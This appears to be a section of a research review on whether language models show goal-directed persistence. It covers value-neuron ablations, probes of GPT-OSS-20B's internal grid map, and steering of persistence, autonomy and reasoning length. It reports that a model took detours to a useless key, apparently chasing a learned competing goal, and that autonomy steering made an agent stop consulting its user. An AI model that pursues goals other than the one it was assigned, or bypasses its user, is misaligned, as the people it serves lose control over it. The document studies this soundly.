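To test whether the value neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero, one layer at a time, in a model with 7 billion parameters. With no neurons set to zero, the model solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark.

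| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

Random neurons are a weak control, because a few parts of a language model are known to be far more influential than the rest. The later version therefore adds four groups of these influential parts, all in layer 2, as controls. Disabling the most damaging group lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. Disabling the value neurons also lowered scores on other benchmarks, by 40.2 points on school mathematics and 16.0 on science questions.

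Xu and colleagues call the ablation results preliminary. Some neurons normally have very large activations, and zeroing those disturbs the model more than zeroing small ones. The choice of value neurons may also depend on which of the model's answers the probe was trained on. They say an independent, preregistered replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results.

### Predicting success and working for it

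Ablation cut the model's accuracy from 75.2% to 1.2%. This looks like a loss of ability, but accuracy figures alone don't show whether the damaged model gave up early or worked as long as before and got the answers wrong. Rats with little dopamine still climbed the barrier when there was no other way to get food, which showed that they had kept the ability. The ablation experiment has no equivalent test.

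The model may also have lost the ability to judge its own work. If it can't tell a promising step from a bad one, it will make more mistakes however long it continues. Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation, because the dopamine neurons proved useful for judging quality, which is a skill. Three models wrote four possible next paragraphs at each stage of a solution, and the researchers used the neurons to choose between them. Average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random.

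Expecting to succeed is also different from working to succeed. A student may not revise for an exam because they are sure of passing, or may revise all night because they expect to fail. Damage to the value neurons could still change how long an agent persists by making it more pessimistic, without changing how much effort it would make for a given chance of success.

The value neurons may partly just reflect how difficult the question is. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they predicted success with an average score of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted success better than the value neurons on both benchmarks.

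Neuron 1,517 behaves somewhat like the dopamine cells in a monkey experiment described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine. The cells fired more when the monkeys received unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light instead, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. But this experiment concerns dopamine's role in learning, whereas the experiments with barriers and levers concern its role in effort. A model's weights do not change while it answers a question, so a prediction error then cannot train it.

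The value neurons also don't seem to be purely a product of training for reward. Xu and colleagues compared a model before and after such training and found that the top 1% of value neurons overlapped by 28%, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. They say their terms describe similar computational roles and do not establish a biological correspondence.

### How GPT-OSS-20B moved through a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked inside GPT-OSS-20B for its representation of the task. The model received a complete grid as text and chose one move at a time, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from fully open to dense mazes. They generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid. A run ended if it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest route.

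The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the layout rather than, for example, favouring moves to the right.

The decline on harder grids suggests limited capability, because a larger maze requires more planning. But a model that put the same small amount of reasoning into every grid would show a similar decline. The researchers used the "low" reasoning setting because at higher settings the model didn't finish reasoning on large, dense grids even with 10,000 tokens.

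The researchers removed the door from the maze that had a key, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. But only 2.8% of all moves were non-optimal, and some of those would have gone towards the key anyway. In a third test, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%).

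Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key acted as a competing goal, and the model took detours because it failed to pursue its assigned goal, not because it couldn't find the way. Alternatively, the model might have misunderstood the task and mistakenly believed that it needed the key.

### A wrong belief or weak pursuit?

To find out what the model represented, the researchers recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They trained a probe on these activations to identify whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, though it often marked several squares around the real goal as the goal. Even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off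 on average.

Suppose the goal is to the right of the agent, but the decoded map puts it straight above. A move up is wrong on the real grid but correct on the map, so a mistaken belief can explain it. A move to the left is wrong on both, so the mistaken belief doesn't explain it. The model may have planned badly, been attracted by something else, or not been pursuing the goal, and the map can't distinguish between these explanations.

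On the most open grids where the model made mistakes, 88.4% of its wrong moves were right on the decoded map, but this share fell to 37.4% in the densest mazes. Errors that a wrong map does not explain therefore make up the largest share of mistakes where planning is hardest, so they are poor evidence that the model pursues its goal weakly.

The decoded map is also only an approximation of whatever the model acts on. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% were optimal on the map. If the model used exactly this map, its moves should fit the map better than the real grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the map, between 61.1% and 86.6% were right on the real grid, depending on its size, so the map contains mistakes that the model did not make.

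To allow for the blur, Arghal and colleagues considered up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal. The maps then explained more of the moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also means that more moves count as optimal for at least one of them, which weakens this evidence.

The probe decoded the map from activations recorded before the model reasoned, but the model chose its move after reasoning. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 75% to 60%, and the activations contained less information about the whole grid and more about the next move.

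A second probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% by chance. Before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves exactly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The model therefore seems to represent some of its route in advance. But the researchers trained this probe on the moves the model actually made, so it could not reveal a plan the model formed and then abandoned. Such a plan would be more direct evidence of a lack of persistence.

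An agent that acts on a clearly mistaken belief may still be pursuing its goal weakly, because the mistake may come from lack of effort. For example, a model that measures a block only once may build the wrong tower because of an error that another measurement might have corrected. Running the grid experiment at several reasoning settings would show whether more reasoning corrects the model's map or only its moves.

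### Steering persistence

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to steer persistence directly in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, along with autonomy, eagerness to use tools, attitude to risk, and deference. For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts meant to bring out a high or low level of it, trained a probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and turned the probe's weights into a steering direction. The steered agent then worked on 50 short scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, handle files, or ask the user for help.

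The persistence direction did not work as intended. At low strength it had no significant effect on how often the agent asked for help or used other tools, and at higher strengths it mostly made the agent less active. Yap measured persistence by the number of turns the agent took, and at one of the higher strengths that number fell. The direction's largest effect was making the agent less likely to ask the user for help. The agent may have finished sooner because it asked fewer questions, and the five-turn limit left little room to persist in any case.

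Steering for autonomy worked much better. Questions to the user fell from 1.04 per scenario to 0.12, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. But all five directions mainly changed whether the agent acted or asked the user. Persistence may not have a separate direction in this model, or counts of turns and tool calls may be too crude to detect it. Yap did not test capability separately. The closest substitute was the share of scenarios in which the agent used no tools, which Yap treated as a sign that steering had made it incoherent.

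### Steering the length of reasoning

More studies have steered how long a model reasons, with differing effects on accuracy. *ThinkEdit* (2025) found a direction that lengthens or shortens reasoning. On school mathematics problems, shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in every model, while longer reasoning raised it in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. On harder problems, longer reasoning did not reliably raise accuracy. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance improved as steering made models think longer. By contrast, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes lengthening and shortening a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on the same school mathematics benchmark without losing accuracy.

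That last result looks most like a change in effort that leaves capability alone. But if the model could already solve these problems with brief reasoning, its accuracy would have stayed the same regardless of how steering affected its effort. Accuracy under steering also measures performance rather than capability. To test capability separately, researchers could keep the steering on and make the model continue reasoning to a fixed length. If a model steered towards short reasoning then recovered its accuracy, the steering had reduced its effort rather than its skill.

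The length of a model's reasoning is also an imperfect measure of effort. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy typically rises as reasoning gets longer and then falls, and that models often write too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones.

Backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another, is closer to persistence after a setback. *RealControlBench* (2026) lists several methods for making models backtrack more or less. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used directions for reasoning behaviours like this to steer models on 50 new tasks. The experiment examined how the reasoning changed, so it doesn't show whether the model's capability changed too.

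Steering studies on other behaviours offer a better design. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steered a model towards refusing harmful requests and measured its general capability on a separate benchmark. It considered only steering strengths that kept at least 80% of the model's original score. Steering only at the start achieved most of the effect, and steering for longer produced slightly more refusals but reduced capability further. An experiment on persistence could copy this design, but it would need a stricter limit because losing a fifth of the benchmark score is a real loss of capability.

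### Information that a model may not use

A probe can find information that plays no part in a model's behaviour. In Yap's experiment, the probes for attitude to risk and eagerness to use tools read the same layer and were almost equally accurate. Steering with the tool direction made the agent use more tools, while steering with the risk direction only suppressed its activity. A probe that predicts when an agent is about to give up might likewise be detecting a side effect of the decision rather than its cause.

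Successful steering has a similar weakness. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, had small models move through a maze in which a wind carried them onto a square that added or subtracted points. In some runs, a message announced the wind three steps ahead. They found a direction in the activations that separated good outcomes from bad ones. Adding this direction changed 3.8% of Qwen3-4B's moves, compared with at most 1% for other directions of the same size.

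An announcement normally had a far greater effect. A bad one changed about 41% of the moves before the wind. If the model relied on the direction to react to such news, removing it should have made the reactions to good and bad announcements more alike, but the difference between them barely changed, from 0.313 to 0.303. The direction could influence the model's moves even though its reactions to announcements hardly depended on it. Similarly, a direction that makes an agent give up sooner may not be what normally determines when it gives up.

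Training can change this. Removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference in reactions by 2% before reinforcement learning in the maze and by 19% afterward. A dissociation found in one version of a model might therefore not hold in the next.

### Drive without a single site

Drive may also have no single location. Arghal and colleagues took a model's activations from one grid and inserted them while the model worked on another grid, where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing the activations in one layer at a time did not change the model's move in any of 456 trials. The move changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. A probe can read the goal's position from one layer, but even this information was too widely distributed for a change in one layer to affect the model's choice.

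Yap's five directions had almost nothing in common numerically, yet they pushed the agent towards the same behaviour. If a model has several routes to persistence, disabling one may leave the others working, so an ablation that doesn't reduce persistence is weak evidence that drive is absent. Ablating many layers at once would be more likely to affect persistence, but also more likely to damage skills.

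Persistence might result from an estimate of the chance of success, a memory of the goal and learned habits about answer length, rather than from a dedicated part of the model. Damage to any of these could make an agent stop sooner, but damage to the first two would also impair skills the agent needs for the task. In such a model, researchers could measure persistence in behaviour but find no part they could switch off to remove drive alone.
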